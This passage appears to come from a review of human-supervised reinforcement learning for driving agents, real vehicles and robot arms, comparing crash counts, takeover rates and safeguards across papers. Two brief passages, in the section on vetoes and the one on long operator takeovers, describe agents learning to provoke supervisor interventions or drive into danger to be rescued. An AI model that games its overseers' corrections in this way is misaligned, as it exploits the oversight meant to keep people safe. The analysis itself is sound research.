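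To see whether the agents depended on their protection, Daneshmand and colleagues switched the recovery controller off after training. Ant kept a high reward of 3,124, with 90 falls during the test, compared with a reward of 299 and 939 falls for PPO. Go1 did worse without the controller than with it, and the controller had still been in charge for about 5% of the steps at the end of training. They also prove a limit on the difference between supervised and unsupervised performance:

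difference in return ≤ 2 r_max β / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step, and β is the share of time the agent would spend outside the safe region if it acted alone, with later steps counting for less. With a γ of 0.99, the limit is informative only if β is below 1%. Nobody can observe β during training, because the agent never acts alone.

### Whether the correction fits a human supervisor

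SafeExplorer's proof assumes that a fixed rule determines who is in control from the state alone. A driver who takes the wheel whenever the car drifts towards the kerb roughly follows such a rule. But people also respond to what happened over the last few seconds, and *Q-OIL* bases its model of human interventions on the robot's recent progress. The argument still holds if the state includes that recent history, even when reactions are slow or erratic, as long as they depend only on what has already happened and not on the action the agent is proposing.

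A veto does depend on the proposed action, and Daneshmand and colleagues say that such interventions fall outside their theorem. When the agent becomes less likely to propose acceleration, the supervisor also has to replace it less often. Leaving out the supervisor's steps misses this effect, which equals

change in the probability of a veto × (value of the supervisor's action − average value in that state)

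If the supervisor's action is worth 8 points and the average is 5, the exact update encourages the agent to provoke vetoes, because each one earns it 3 points more than average. The simplified update omits this effect, which is an advantage for a car that will later drive alone. If the supervisor's action is an emergency stop worth 1 point, the exact update discourages the agent from provoking vetoes. The simplified update omits this effect too, so the agent has to learn to avoid vetoes from a penalty or label for the rejected action.

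A person also couldn't have done the recovery controller's job in these experiments. On HalfCheetah, an average recovery lasted about a quarter of a second, less time than a person needs to react. One training run on Ant took the equivalent of 111 hours of robot time. A human supervisor would have had to watch all of it and control the robot for about 31 hours.

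## How much safer is supervised training in driving simulators?

A car in traffic gives its supervisor more time to react than a running robot does. In a simulator, researchers can also train agents with nobody watching and count the crashes. Several teams have compared crashes with and without a human supervisor, mostly in MetaDrive.

### How researchers count the crashes

MetaDrive builds its roads from straights, curves, ramps, junctions and roundabouts, and adds traffic, cones and warning triangles. Li and colleagues trained HACO on 50 of these scenes and tested it on another 50. The agent received the car's speed and heading, directions to its destination and 240 distance readings like those of a laser scanner. During training, a person sat with their hands on a steering wheel and took over when a crash seemed close, but nobody supervised the tests.

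Each collision with a vehicle or an obstacle counts as a safety violation. Peng and colleagues, who tested PVP in the same simulator, count one violation for every time step in which the car is touching something. At ten steps a second, a car that scrapes along a truck for half a second adds five violations, so the total can exceed the number of separate accidents. A crash doesn't end the drive, and a test drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination, even if it hit something on the way.

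Both teams also used CARLA, a simulator with ready-made towns. HACO trained in one town for 8,000 steps and then completed 35% of its drives in another, the same share as an unsupervised PPO agent after 500,000 steps. HACO averaged 12 crashes per test drive, compared with PPO's 81. PVP completed 73% of its drives after 24,000 steps, but it trained and tested in the same town. These results are evidence of fast learning, but neither team reports how often the cars crashed while training in CARLA. The evidence on safety during training therefore comes from MetaDrive.

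### Thirty crashes instead of thousands

Li and colleagues trained HACO for 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and a person controlled the car for 28% of those steps. Their unsupervised agents trained for a million steps, or 28 hours of simulated driving. One used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, with a penalty for each crash. Another used a constrained version of SAC with a limit of one crash per drive. Peng and colleagues also compared PVP with TD3, the off-policy algorithm they built it on, and with a person driving alone. Their supervisor in the main comparison used a keyboard.

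| Training | Crashes | Steps | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, human supervisor | 30 | 30,000 | 1.0 | 83% |
| PVP, human supervisor | 77 | 40,000 | 1.9 | 86% |
| SAC with crash penalty | 2,760 | 1,000,000 | 2.8 | 82% |
| Constrained SAC | 1,840 | 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 73% |
| TD3 | 1,740 | 1,000,000 | 1.7 | 70% |
| PPO with crash penalty | 24,340 | 1,000,000 | 24.3 | 69% |
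| Person driving alone | 39 | 30,000 | 1.3 | 97% |

HACO had about 90 times fewer crashes than SAC while training to the same success rate. Once trained, the two agents were about equally safe, with 0.79 crashes per test drive for HACO and 0.73 for SAC, so HACO was safer only during training.

The human supervisor prevented crashes even when the agent learned almost nothing. Li and colleagues also ran HG-DAgger, which trains the agent to copy the supervisor's corrections. They counted only 38 crashes, but the trained agent completed just 4% of its test drives. An agent that imitated an hour of recorded human driving endangered no one during training but completed only 1% of its test drives.

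Thirty crashes in 50 minutes is still one every 100 seconds. No one would accept that rate on a real road, even at 40 km/h, MetaDrive's speed limit for cars driven with a steering wheel.

### Fewer steps or fewer crashes per step

HACO had about 90 times fewer crashes than SAC during training, mostly because it trained for 33 times fewer steps. Its crash rate per step was 2.7 times lower.

A newer method shows a larger drop in the crash rate. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces H-DSAC, which combines PVP's labels of +1 and −1 with an algorithm that estimates the spread of possible returns as well as their average. With a person at a steering wheel, H-DSAC crashed 32 times in 50,000 steps, while the paper's SAC agent crashed 7,940 times in a million. H-DSAC completed 83% of its test drives.

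| Comparison | Reduction in total crashes | Reduction in steps | Reduction in crashes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO and SAC | 92 times | 33 times | 2.7 times |
| PVP with a keyboard and TD3 | 23 times | 25 times | none (10% more) |
| PVP with a wheel and TD3 | 145 times | 25 times | 5.8 times |
| H-DSAC and SAC | 247 times | 20 times | 12 times |

The shorter training is the larger factor in every row, but the averages probably understate the supervisor's effect. SAC drove fairly well for much of its million steps, while a supervised agent is a beginner for most of its short training. Comparing the first 30,000 steps of both would be fairer.

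The published totals allow a rough estimate. Peng and colleagues' human driver crashed 39 times, or 0.39 times per drive, which implies 100 drives of about 300 steps each. If SAC's drives were about as long, its 0.73 crashes per test drive correspond to 2.4 per 1,000 steps at the end of training. It averaged 2.8 over all of training, so it crashed only about 330 times more than a trained agent would have over the same number of steps. Even if all of those extra crashes came in the first 30,000 steps, SAC would have crashed about 400 times in that period, or 13 times as often as HACO.

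The SAC agent in Li, Wang and colleagues' experiments seems to have crashed much more often at the start of training. By the same calculation, it ended at about 3.3 crashes per 1,000 steps, less than half its average of 7.9. Results varied so widely between runs that these estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude. They suggest that a person reduces a beginner's crash rate by more than the factor of 2.7 in the table, though probably not by a factor of 90.

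The number of steps also depends on when the researchers chose to stop. *Human as AI Mentor* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) tested HAIM-DRL, an extension of HACO, which passed a return of 300 on the test roads after 10,000 steps. The unsupervised agents needed about 200,000. By that measure, supervision reduced the number of training steps by a factor of 20 rather than 33.

Shortening training further should reduce the number of crashes. The predictive method of Cai and colleagues took only 10,000 steps with a human supervisor, which would mean about ten crashes at HACO's crash rate. But the total stays low only if the task can be learned in about an hour. A car that needs weeks of practice, or that never stops learning, would keep crashing at the supervised rate of one crash per 1,000 steps, or 36 per hour of driving.

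### The supervisor's own crashes

A supervisor who crashes when driving alone will also crash during some takeovers. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the person driving alone with a keyboard had 1.3 crashes per 1,000 steps, and PVP's supervised training had 1.9, about one and a half times as many. Li, Wang and colleagues report 0.46 for their human driver and 0.64 for H-DSAC, a similar ratio. (The two papers list the same success rate and the same number of crashes per drive for their human drivers, so the second comparison may not be fully independent.)

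The supervisor's driving skill may not be the main limit on safety during training. The human expert in Huang and colleagues' experiments averaged 0.03 crashes per drive, compared with 0.16 for the expert in the original HACO experiments, yet supervised training led to about 30 crashes in both. Most of these crashes may have happened because the person took over too late, which good driving can't always make up for. This is a guess, because the teams don't report who was in control at each crash.

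### One method, very different scores

HACO completed 83% of its test drives in its own paper, but only 14% when Peng and colleagues ran it again for their comparison with PVP. All three of HACO's creators worked on that comparison, so the drop was not due to a rival team mishandling an unfamiliar method. Peng and colleagues also tried other controls.

| Controls | HACO: crashes | HACO: successful test drives | PVP: crashes | PVP: successful test drives |
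|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 42 | 36% | 12 | 81% |
| Gamepad | 55 | 0% | 21 | 92% |
| Keyboard | 130 | 14% | 77 | 86% |

All of these runs lasted 40,000 steps. Peng and colleagues explain that people using a gamepad tend to push the stick as far as it goes. Agents trained with HACO are prone to copying such extreme actions, which PVP's fixed labels prevent. This would explain the gamepad result, but HACO also did much worse with a steering wheel than in its own paper. The new runs used a learning rate three times as high as in that paper and batches of 128 records instead of 1,024. Each HACO result in the table comes from a single run, so chance may also have played a part.

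The supervisor's controls affected safety much more than learning. PVP had over six times as many crashes with a keyboard as with a steering wheel, but its success rate was slightly higher with the keyboard. A keyboard changes the steering in small increments, which may be too slow for an emergency. Comparing crash totals from different papers therefore requires checking which controls the supervisors used.

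Huang and colleagues reproduced HACO's original result almost exactly, with a success rate of 83% and an average of 30.05 crashes, compared with 30.14 in the original. Crash totals typically varied by about 11 from run to run, so one would expect a larger difference. Their results for some comparison agents also match the HACO paper's to the last digit. These similarities make it hard to tell how much of the replication consists of new runs.

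PVP has better support. Li, Wang and colleagues ran it three times with a steering wheel, and the agents completed an average of 80% of their test drives, close to the 81% in the original single run with a wheel. The crash counts differ more, with 34 in 50,000 steps compared with 12 in 40,000 in the original run.

The unsupervised results also vary. Peng and colleagues report the same figures for SAC, PPO and constrained SAC as HACO does, so the two papers share one set of results. Li, Wang and colleagues trained their own SAC agent in MetaDrive, on 20 scenes instead of 50, and it crashed almost three times as often as the earlier SAC agent. If they had used the earlier SAC result, H-DSAC's total crashes would have been lower by a factor of 86 instead of 247.

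The experiments involved few people. Li and colleagues ran each HACO experiment with one person and repeated the main one three times. Peng and colleagues recruited five students with driving licences and video game experience, who had to complete at least ten drives before the experiments began. Huang and colleagues used one driver with seven years' experience. Peng and colleagues reported results for the best version of each agent from any point in training, which makes the success rate look somewhat better than if they had chosen the version in advance.

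Despite these problems, every supervised run in these four papers had far fewer crashes than any unsupervised run. The supervised run with the most crashes, HACO with a keyboard, had 130, while the unsupervised agent with the fewest had 1,740. It is well established that human supervision greatly reduces the number of crashes in this simulator, but the exact factor is not.

### Driving that suits the cars behind

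In tests, HACO's agents averaged a return of 349 and SAC's averaged 387, although both reached their destinations equally often. The return includes a bonus for speed, so the lower score reflects the caution that HACO's agents learned from their supervisors.

Caution can also cause trouble for other drivers. Huang and colleagues simulated a line of human-driven cars behind the agent, using a standard formula for how people follow the car ahead. Their method, HAIM-DRL, learns from takeovers as HACO does, but adds a penalty for disturbing traffic. When the agent changes speed abruptly, the computer predicts how the average speed of the following cars will change and penalizes the agent accordingly. The agent learns a third value function, which estimates these penalties over the rest of the drive, and chooses actions that keep them low.

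The rate of disturbances fell from 3.8% with HACO to 2.3% with HAIM-DRL. (One table in the paper gives 0.23%, but the text and another table fit 2.3%.) In one drive that Huang and colleagues chose as an illustration, the HACO car stopped three times and sometimes braked at more than 10 m/s², about as hard as a real car can. The HAIM-DRL car stopped once, to give way at a roundabout.

The traffic cost made little difference to safety. HAIM-DRL had 30 crashes in 30,000 steps and completed 85% of its test drives, about the same as HACO. When Huang and colleagues removed the traffic cost, the success rate stayed at 85% and the disturbances rose to 3.5%. The person controlled the car for 26% of the training steps, compared with 28% for HACO. Smoother driving is still worthwhile, particularly for a car that learns on roads other people are using, but a designer shouldn't expect it to prevent the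 agent's own collisions.

### Forty supervisors on one road

*Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) had the largest group of supervisors. Forty people helped train agents to overtake other vehicles on a simulated two-lane road, where pedestrians sometimes crossed. The agent controlled only the steering. A person took over by turning the wheel more than five degrees, and the agent regained control once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds.

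The method, Hug-DRL, learns from the reward and also imitates the person's actions. The higher the estimated value of the person's action relative to the agent's own, the more strongly Hug-DRL imitates it. It relies less on the person as training goes on. In the main experiment, ten licensed drivers each supervised a training run of 500 episodes. Episodes, which ended when the car crashed or reached the finish line, lasted 93 steps on average with Hug-DRL and 44 with an unsupervised TD3 agent.

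Longer episodes mean that the car got farther before crashing, but Wu and colleagues don't report the number of crashes. Participants watched only 30 of every 100 episodes. Their screens were off for the other 70, so they couldn't intervene to prevent crashes. Unprevented crashes are acceptable in a simulator, but the experiment tested whether occasional human help speeds up learning, and is weak evidence about safety during training.

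The same ten people later supervised another run from start to finish. They controlled the car for 25% of the steps, up from 15%, and found the work more burdensome. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in reward and conclude that occasional supervision is a good option. But a study of ten people can easily miss a real difference. While nobody was intervening, the agent scored −0.26 under continuous supervision and −0.42 under occasional supervision (p = 0.064, just above the usual threshold of 0.05).

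The conclusion that supervisors need no particular skill has the same weakness. Ten people who had not practised on the simulator produced agents with an average reward of −0.48, compared with −0.21 for people who had. The difference was not significant (p = 0.11), but it was in the expected direction. The comparison of people with and without a driving licence involved only five in each group.

The trained Hug-DRL agents completed every test drive in five new situations, while the unsupervised agent completed 84.6%. Two other methods that learned from human takeovers completed fewer still, 76.9% and 65.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that poor human actions disrupted the agents' learning. The percentages fit 26 drives per method, which would mean Hug-DRL completed four more drives than the unsupervised agent.

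In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues try to reduce the work further by training a model to imitate the participant and stand in for them. The agent replays a human action more often if its value function rates that action well above the agent's own choice. The stand-in reacts as consistently at the end of a session as at the beginning, so results obtained with it can't show how well a person would do.

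Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when the person stops helping. Fifteen people corrected agents that could already drive, but only during the first ten of 30 episodes. All three methods scored just over 1 during those ten episodes. In the remaining 20, Hug-DRL averaged 0.92, but the simplest method's score fell to 0.19. That method uses the person's actions to update the agent's value estimates but doesn't train the policy to imitate them.

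## What happened when real vehicles learned under a safety driver?

Few teams have let a real vehicle learn on the road. These teams' experiments show that a vehicle can learn simple driving in a few hours, but the experiments are far too short to measure how often serious accidents would happen.

### Fifteen minutes on a private road

Kendall and colleagues say their 2018 experiment was the first in which an agent drove a real car using deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks. Another team had used reinforcement learning in 2007 to teach a car to follow an obstacle-free GPS path. Kendall's team used a Renault Twizy, a 500-kilogram electric two-seater. The reward was forward speed, and each episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h.

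The agent received the car's speed, its steering angle and the image from one camera on the roof. One version learned from the raw image, and another from a second neural network's short summary of it. The team compared both versions with random actions and with driving straight at a constant speed.

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Interventions on the 250 m test |
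|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead | – | – | – | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 299 m | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned from summaries | 11 | 196 m | 15 minutes | 0 |

The better agent learned to drive the whole road after driving only 196 metres in training, which is less than the road's length and takes about 70 seconds at 10 km/h. Much of the quarter of an hour of training went on other things, such as updating the networks, which took about 25 seconds after each episode.

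The car learned to stay in its lane on one road. Kendall and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so at ten decisions a second the agent considered rewards only about one second ahead, or less than three metres at its top speed. That is enough to follow a bend, but watching for pedestrians requires looking much farther ahead. The agent also learned nothing about traffic, because the team discarded any episode that another driver interrupted.

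The 15 minutes are a best case, because the table gives each agent's best result and the team had already tuned the algorithm in a simulator. Kendall and colleagues also expected the agent to get less information as the car improved, because the driver would intervene less often and interventions are among the few signals the agent gets.

### Less than three hours on a campus

In a more ambitious experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues used H-DSAC, the extension of PVP, to train an unmanned ground vehicle on the roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. They trained it on one route and tested it on that route and a second one. The supervisor could take over at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training was not divided into episodes, so the vehicle kept driving after a takeover.

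Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which is almost 2.8 hours, though Li, Wang and colleagues report about two. For the first 17 minutes the vehicle moved more or less at random and the supervisor took over often. Over the next 50 minutes it learned to drive straight, though its speed still varied, and the supervisor took over less often.

After about 83 minutes, the team introduced harder situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and takeovers increased again. They had fallen by minute 100, and after about 133 minutes the vehicle could complete the route without help. The rise shows that the takeover rate depends on the difficulty of the road as well as the agent's skill, so a team could lower the rate just by choosing quieter streets.

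In the tests, the vehicle completed the first route, where it stopped for a crossing pedestrian. On the second, it got around an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and handled a busy junction. This is some evidence that it had learned more than one route, although both were on the same campus. Li, Wang and colleagues don't say how many test drives they made.

Separate software detected objects with a laser scanner and turned them into 240 distances, much like the readings in MetaDrive. The agent received these distances, its position in the lane and its next 30 checkpoints, so it did not have to learn to detect objects itself. This helps explain how it could learn in under three hours from a random start. It also means the agent could not react to a cyclist the software missed, though a supervisor watching the road could.

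Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that H-DSAC can learn on real roads with "low safety costs". Their evidence for the low costs comes from the simulator, where they counted crashes. For the campus experiment, they don't report the number of collisions or near misses, the vehicle's size, its usual speed or the length of the routes. The experiment shows that such training is feasible, but it doesn't establish how safe the training was.

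### A second paper about the same drive

*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method. The agent first learns from takeovers, as in H-DSAC. It then copies its policy and improves the copy with an ordinary reward and no human supervisor, so that it can outperform the person who taught it.

Switching to a reward can ruin what the agent has learned, so the computer lets the copy drive only when it is probably better than the original. For each policy it estimates an expected return Q and a standard deviation σ, and calculates

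confidence = Φ( (Q_copy − Q_original) / √(σ²_copy + σ²_original) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the copy's action has an expected return of 110 and the original's 100, with standard deviations of 6 and 8. The fraction is then 10/10 = 1 and the confidence is 84%. The team required 85%, so the original policy keeps driving. If the copy's expected return rises to 111, the confidence is 86% and the copy takes control.

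In MetaDrive, the second stage raised the share of successful test drives from 83% to 91% and halved the crashes per drive. Performance fell by 20% during training, compared with 70% when the agent switched to the reward without this check. The second stage had 140 crashes in 950,000 steps, or one every 11 minutes of simulated driving. That rate is lower than in the supervised first stage, but still too high for any university to allow around its students.

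The vehicle in this study did learn on the road. However, the campus, the two routes, the 100,000 steps and the test situations all match those in the H-DSAC paper, which appeared a few months later. The two papers apparently describe one experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues describe only supervised driving on the campus, with no results from the unsupervised second stage. The confidence check, the paper's main new idea, is therefore supported only by simulation.

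### Vehicles that learned without a human supervisor

The newest experiments on real vehicles replace the person who intervenes during training. For SOAR-Flow, described in *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a human driver first recorded 24 trips around an obstacle. The vehicle copied these trips, then practised on two harder obstacle courses while a program checked each planned move and replaced any that led too close to an obstacle.

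In the final test, the vehicle faced an unfamiliar right-angled bend with two obstacles. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with the safety program's corrections switched off. A policy that only copied the recordings succeeded in 11, and the controller inside the safety program succeeded in 17. Practice clearly worked better than copying alone, but it beat the controller by only two attempts.

Another approach is to let the vehicle crash where crashes do little harm. *ReBound* (2026) describes a vehicle that learned by hitting things on a laboratory track, with a separate policy that freed it after each collision so nobody had to reposition it. Its driving improved substantially after about 600 episodes, and it drove continuous laps in the second half of training. These results come from a single training run. Hundreds of failed attempts are acceptable on a track with nobody on it, but a safety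 driver on a road is supposed to prevent this kind of learning.

People have also helped to retrain vehicles that could already drive. In *Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning With Sim-to-Real Transfer for Autonomous Navigation*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained a ground vehicle's policy in simulation and used it outdoors. Their project page also shows a person guiding the physical vehicle through further training in a situation missing from the simulation. Starting with a working policy reduces the dangerous beginner phase. *Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* does all the human-guided learning in simulation and transfers the result to a real vehicle.

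In *Learning from Human Driving*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that cars keep learning from their drivers' corrections after deployment, but they tested this only in the CARLA simulator. Drivers corrected the agent with a keyboard. On long routes, the best agent's overall driving score rose from 27 to 36 out of 100, but its score for obeying traffic rules fell from 0.72 to 0.65, perhaps because it drove farther and had more chances to break them. Shi and colleagues name sensor noise and communication delays as problems for a real car. A delay would also leave the driver less time to prevent an accident.

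### What a few hours can show about rare accidents

The experiments differ so much that their results are hard to compare.

| Experiment | Protection | Road | Traffic | Speed | Learning on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | Safety driver | 250 m of private road | None | Up to 10 km/h | 15 minutes |
| H-DSAC | Safety driver | Campus roads, length not given | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars | Not given | 2.8 hours |
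| SOAR-Flow | Software | Two obstacle courses | None | Not given | Time not given |
| *ReBound* | None | Laboratory track | None | About 5 km/h on average for a comparison agent | More than 600 episodes |

Suppose that the campus vehicle had no collisions at all. If collisions happen independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This probability falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so a clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above

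λ = 3 / T

For 2.8 hours, the upper limit on the collision rate is about one an hour. That would still be far better than HACO's 36 an hour in the simulator, but much too high for driving on public roads. To show that a car crashes less than once in 100,000 kilometres, a team would need to drive 300,000 kilometres without a crash, which would take 30,000 hours at 10 km/h.

The same problem affects the tests after training. SOAR-Flow succeeded in all 20 attempts on each of its two practice courses, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% on each.

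The calculation also overstates the evidence from the training runs, because an agent's collision rate changes as it learns. Most of the danger probably comes in the first minutes, so adding hours at the end of a run reveals little about the risk at the start. Repeated runs from the start would be more informative, ideally with different supervisors. Takeovers and near misses happen often enough to count in a few hours, and publishing them with the distance driven would at least show how often the supervisor had to intervene.

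### How companies learn from takeovers

Companies that develop self-driving cars describe a different way of learning. The car drives with a fixed policy and records what happens. Engineers later train a new version on recordings or in simulation, and can test it before any car uses it. The safety driver therefore never has to deal with random exploration or a policy that changed a minute ago, but the car can repeat the same mistake every day until the next update.

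Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a central AI model that supports realistic simulation at extremely large scale. The model also supplies feedback for reinforcement learning during training and for the Critic, a second system that evaluates the driving. Waymo therefore uses reinforcement learning, but with simulated experience that no safety driver could supervise.

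Wayve, the company Kendall runs, began with the Twizy. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, Wayve employees then recorded less than 40 hours of driving around Cambridge, and a model trained on these recordings could soon drive around the block. Sequoia Capital reports in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that Wayve now trains on data from several countries and many kinds of vehicle, and also trains models that simulate how a scene will develop. Sequoia writes as an investor, but its account is consistent with a move away from learning one road at a time.

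*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study with a contact at the Chinese carmaker Changan, gives the most detailed description of learning from real takeovers. Production vehicles drove in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai and saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after each takeover. The team used 11,162 of these recordings, or about 186 hours of driving, more than 60 times as much as on the Tianjin campus. About 36% of the takeovers in the raw logs concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, 34% concerned lane changes and 22% concerned obstacles. A fleet's takeovers therefore reflect everything that drivers dislike, of which danger is only a part.

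Ren and colleagues point out that drivers often take over too late or without need. To correct for lateness, they shift the driver's recorded path earlier by a time Δ, in steps of half a second:

new position after t seconds = recorded position at (t + Δ) − recorded position at Δ

Suppose a car approaches a stopped van at 10 metres per second and the driver starts braking two seconds later. With a Δ of one second, the car learns to brake ten metres earlier than the driver did. This addresses a weakness of PVP, which rewards braking where the driver braked. But the shifted path can be wrong for its new location. In two of the team's examples, some shifted paths ran off the drivable area.

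A second network therefore compares the shifted paths with the car's own plans and variations on them. It learns to treat the driving in the six seconds before a takeover as undesirable. A new path replaces the recorded one only within those six seconds, and only if its score is clearly higher. If the driver took over for no good reason, the car's original plan can remain in place.

The success rate rose from 71% to 82%, compared with 75% when the car only imitated the drivers. This is good evidence that the timing of takeovers needs correcting. However, the tests took place in scenes reconstructed from real recordings, not on the road. The method also depends on the driver taking over in time, which the safety driver in the fatal Tempe crash of 2018 failed to do.

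Takeover records can also provide scenes for trial and error in simulation. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), some of whom are from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, reject real-world exploration in *Learning from Mistakes* because it carries high safety risks and much of it is wasted on irrelevant situations. Their agent instead tries different actions in two-second simulations of the moments around a takeover, and loses 30 points if it collides. Together with training on the second before each takeover, this increased the average time to collision by 12% over an earlier model.

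The expert that took over in that study was a program with perfect knowledge of the scene in the CARLA simulator. *TakeAD* (2025) also used simulated takeovers, fine-tuning a driving policy first to imitate them and then to prefer them. In Gao and colleagues' reconstructed scenes, the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does. A real driver might brake to let the agent in or be startled by a sudden manoeuvre, but these cars don't react.

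## How is human intervention used to train real robots?

A robot arm bolted to a table is easier to supervise than a car. It works in a small space, it can usually stop without falling over, and its failures seldom endanger anyone outside the laboratory. Several teams have therefore let real arms learn delicate tasks while a person corrects them.

Researchers usually compare later methods with HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning), which Luo and colleagues used to train robot arms to assemble furniture and computer parts.

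### How HIL-SERL trains an arm

Before training, the operator steers the arm to collect about 200 camera images of the task finished and 1,000 of it unfinished, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these images supplies the reward. The agent earns points when the classifier labels the task complete and nothing otherwise, apart from a small penalty for needless gripper movements. This reward doesn't distinguish a gentle failure from a hard collision, so the agent learns to avoid collisions only if they make the attempt fail.

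The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot begins to practise, choosing ten actions a second. When the operator moves the 3D mouse, the operator's action replaces the robot's.

The computer keeps two buffers. The first holds the demonstrations and every step of human control, and the second holds all the practice, including those same human steps. Each training batch takes half its data from each buffer. Suppose the demonstrations contain 1,000 steps and the robot has practised for 10,000 steps, 1,000 of them under human control. In a batch of 200 steps, all 100 from the first buffer are human, as are about ten of the 100 from the second. Human actions therefore make up about 55% of the batch, although people produced only 18% of the data.

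Peng and colleagues balanced PVP's data in much the same way, but HIL-SERL learns only from the executed actions and the reward. Unlike PVP, it doesn't assign a low value to the action the operator rejected. The operator's action gains value only if it helps to complete the task, so the agent can still find a better one.

### When to take over, and for how long

Operators intervene often at first, to show the robot how to finish the task from different positions, and less as it improves. By the end of training, the share of steps under human control fell to zero. Luo and colleagues found that the robot learned faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

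They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task for the robot, especially early in training. The agent then overestimates its values, and training can become unstable. This is probably because of the update rule. Suppose the robot has jammed a memory card at an angle, and the operator takes over and inserts it correctly in 30 steps. With a discount factor of 0.97 and a reward of 1, the operator's first action has a value of about 0.4. The network has no data on other actions in that position, so it may give the agent's own actions a similar value, and part of that value is passed back to the mistake that jammed the card. But the robot can't yet free the card by itself, so the position is worth almost nothing without the operator. The simulated car that drove to the edge of the road to be rescued had learned from the same kind of error.

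### A force limit beneath the learner

The agent doesn't drive the motors directly. For most tasks, it sends a target position ten times a second to a controller, which runs 1,000 times a second and pulls the gripper towards the target like a damped spring. A distant target means a strong pull, and if something blocks the way, the arm could break it. The controller therefore never lets the target lie more than a set distance Δ from the gripper's current position. The spring and damper forces together then stay below

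k_p Δ + 2 k_d Δ f

where k_p is the stiffness of the spring, k_d is the damping and f is the number of control cycles per second. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a target 10 centimetres below the surface of a table would press the gripper down with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object. If Δ is one centimetre, the spring contributes at most 10 newtons. The second term is a worst case for the damping, in which the gap swings from one limit to the other within a single cycle. A softer spring would also reduce the force, but it would make the arm less accurate.

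The controller limits the force within a thousandth of a second, long before a person could react. However, it has no information about what the gripper is touching, and a force that is harmless to a table may still bend the pins of a computer part. Luo and colleagues describe no such limit for their two fast tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, where the agent commands forces directly.

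Other teams use similar safeguards while their robots learn. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, software confines the gripper to a box. For closing a rubbish bin, the box measures 21 by 22 by 19 centimetres, but the gripper can rotate freely inside it.

### Every attempt a success

HIL-SERL needed 1 to 2.5 hours of training for every task except fitting a timing belt, which took six hours. Luo and colleagues then tested each trained agent 100 times without human help, and every attempt succeeded. Imitation learning succeeded in 49.7% of attempts on average.

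| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fitting the top panel of a shelf | 1 hour | 35% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Mounting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
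| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whipping out a Jenga block | 1.25 hours | 8% | – | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

The comparison is fairly strict because, for most tasks, the imitating agent was trained with HG-DAgger on as many practice episodes as HIL-SERL, with a similar amount of correction. The gap therefore comes mainly from learning by reward. An imitator also copies the operator's hesitations, while a discounted reward favours finishing quickly.

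An agent that succeeds a hundred times in a row could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%, and the tests closely resembled the training. In the memory card task, the starting position varied by only a few centimetres and degrees. Luo and colleagues didn't test the agents in unstructured surroundings.

Without corrections, agents given 200 demonstrations inserted the memory card in 48% of attempts and never completed the dashboard task. But they flipped the object in the pan every time, so live correction is not necessary for every task.

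For the Jenga task, where live correction was impractical, a person marked each two-second attempt as a success or a failure and then prepared the tower for the next one. The agent could safely make mistakes because a failure only meant restacking some wooden blocks.

### HIL-SERL in other laboratories

Two teams compared HIL-SERL with methods they had designed, each on its own tasks. The table shows how often each trained agent succeeded without help. The first four tasks come from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, which presents the SiLRI method, and the last three come from *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

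| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a rubbish bin | 93% | 93% | 100% | – |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 53% | 27% | 67% | – |
| Hanging up a decorative knot | 53% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Picking up a spoon | 87% | 47% | 87% | – |
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

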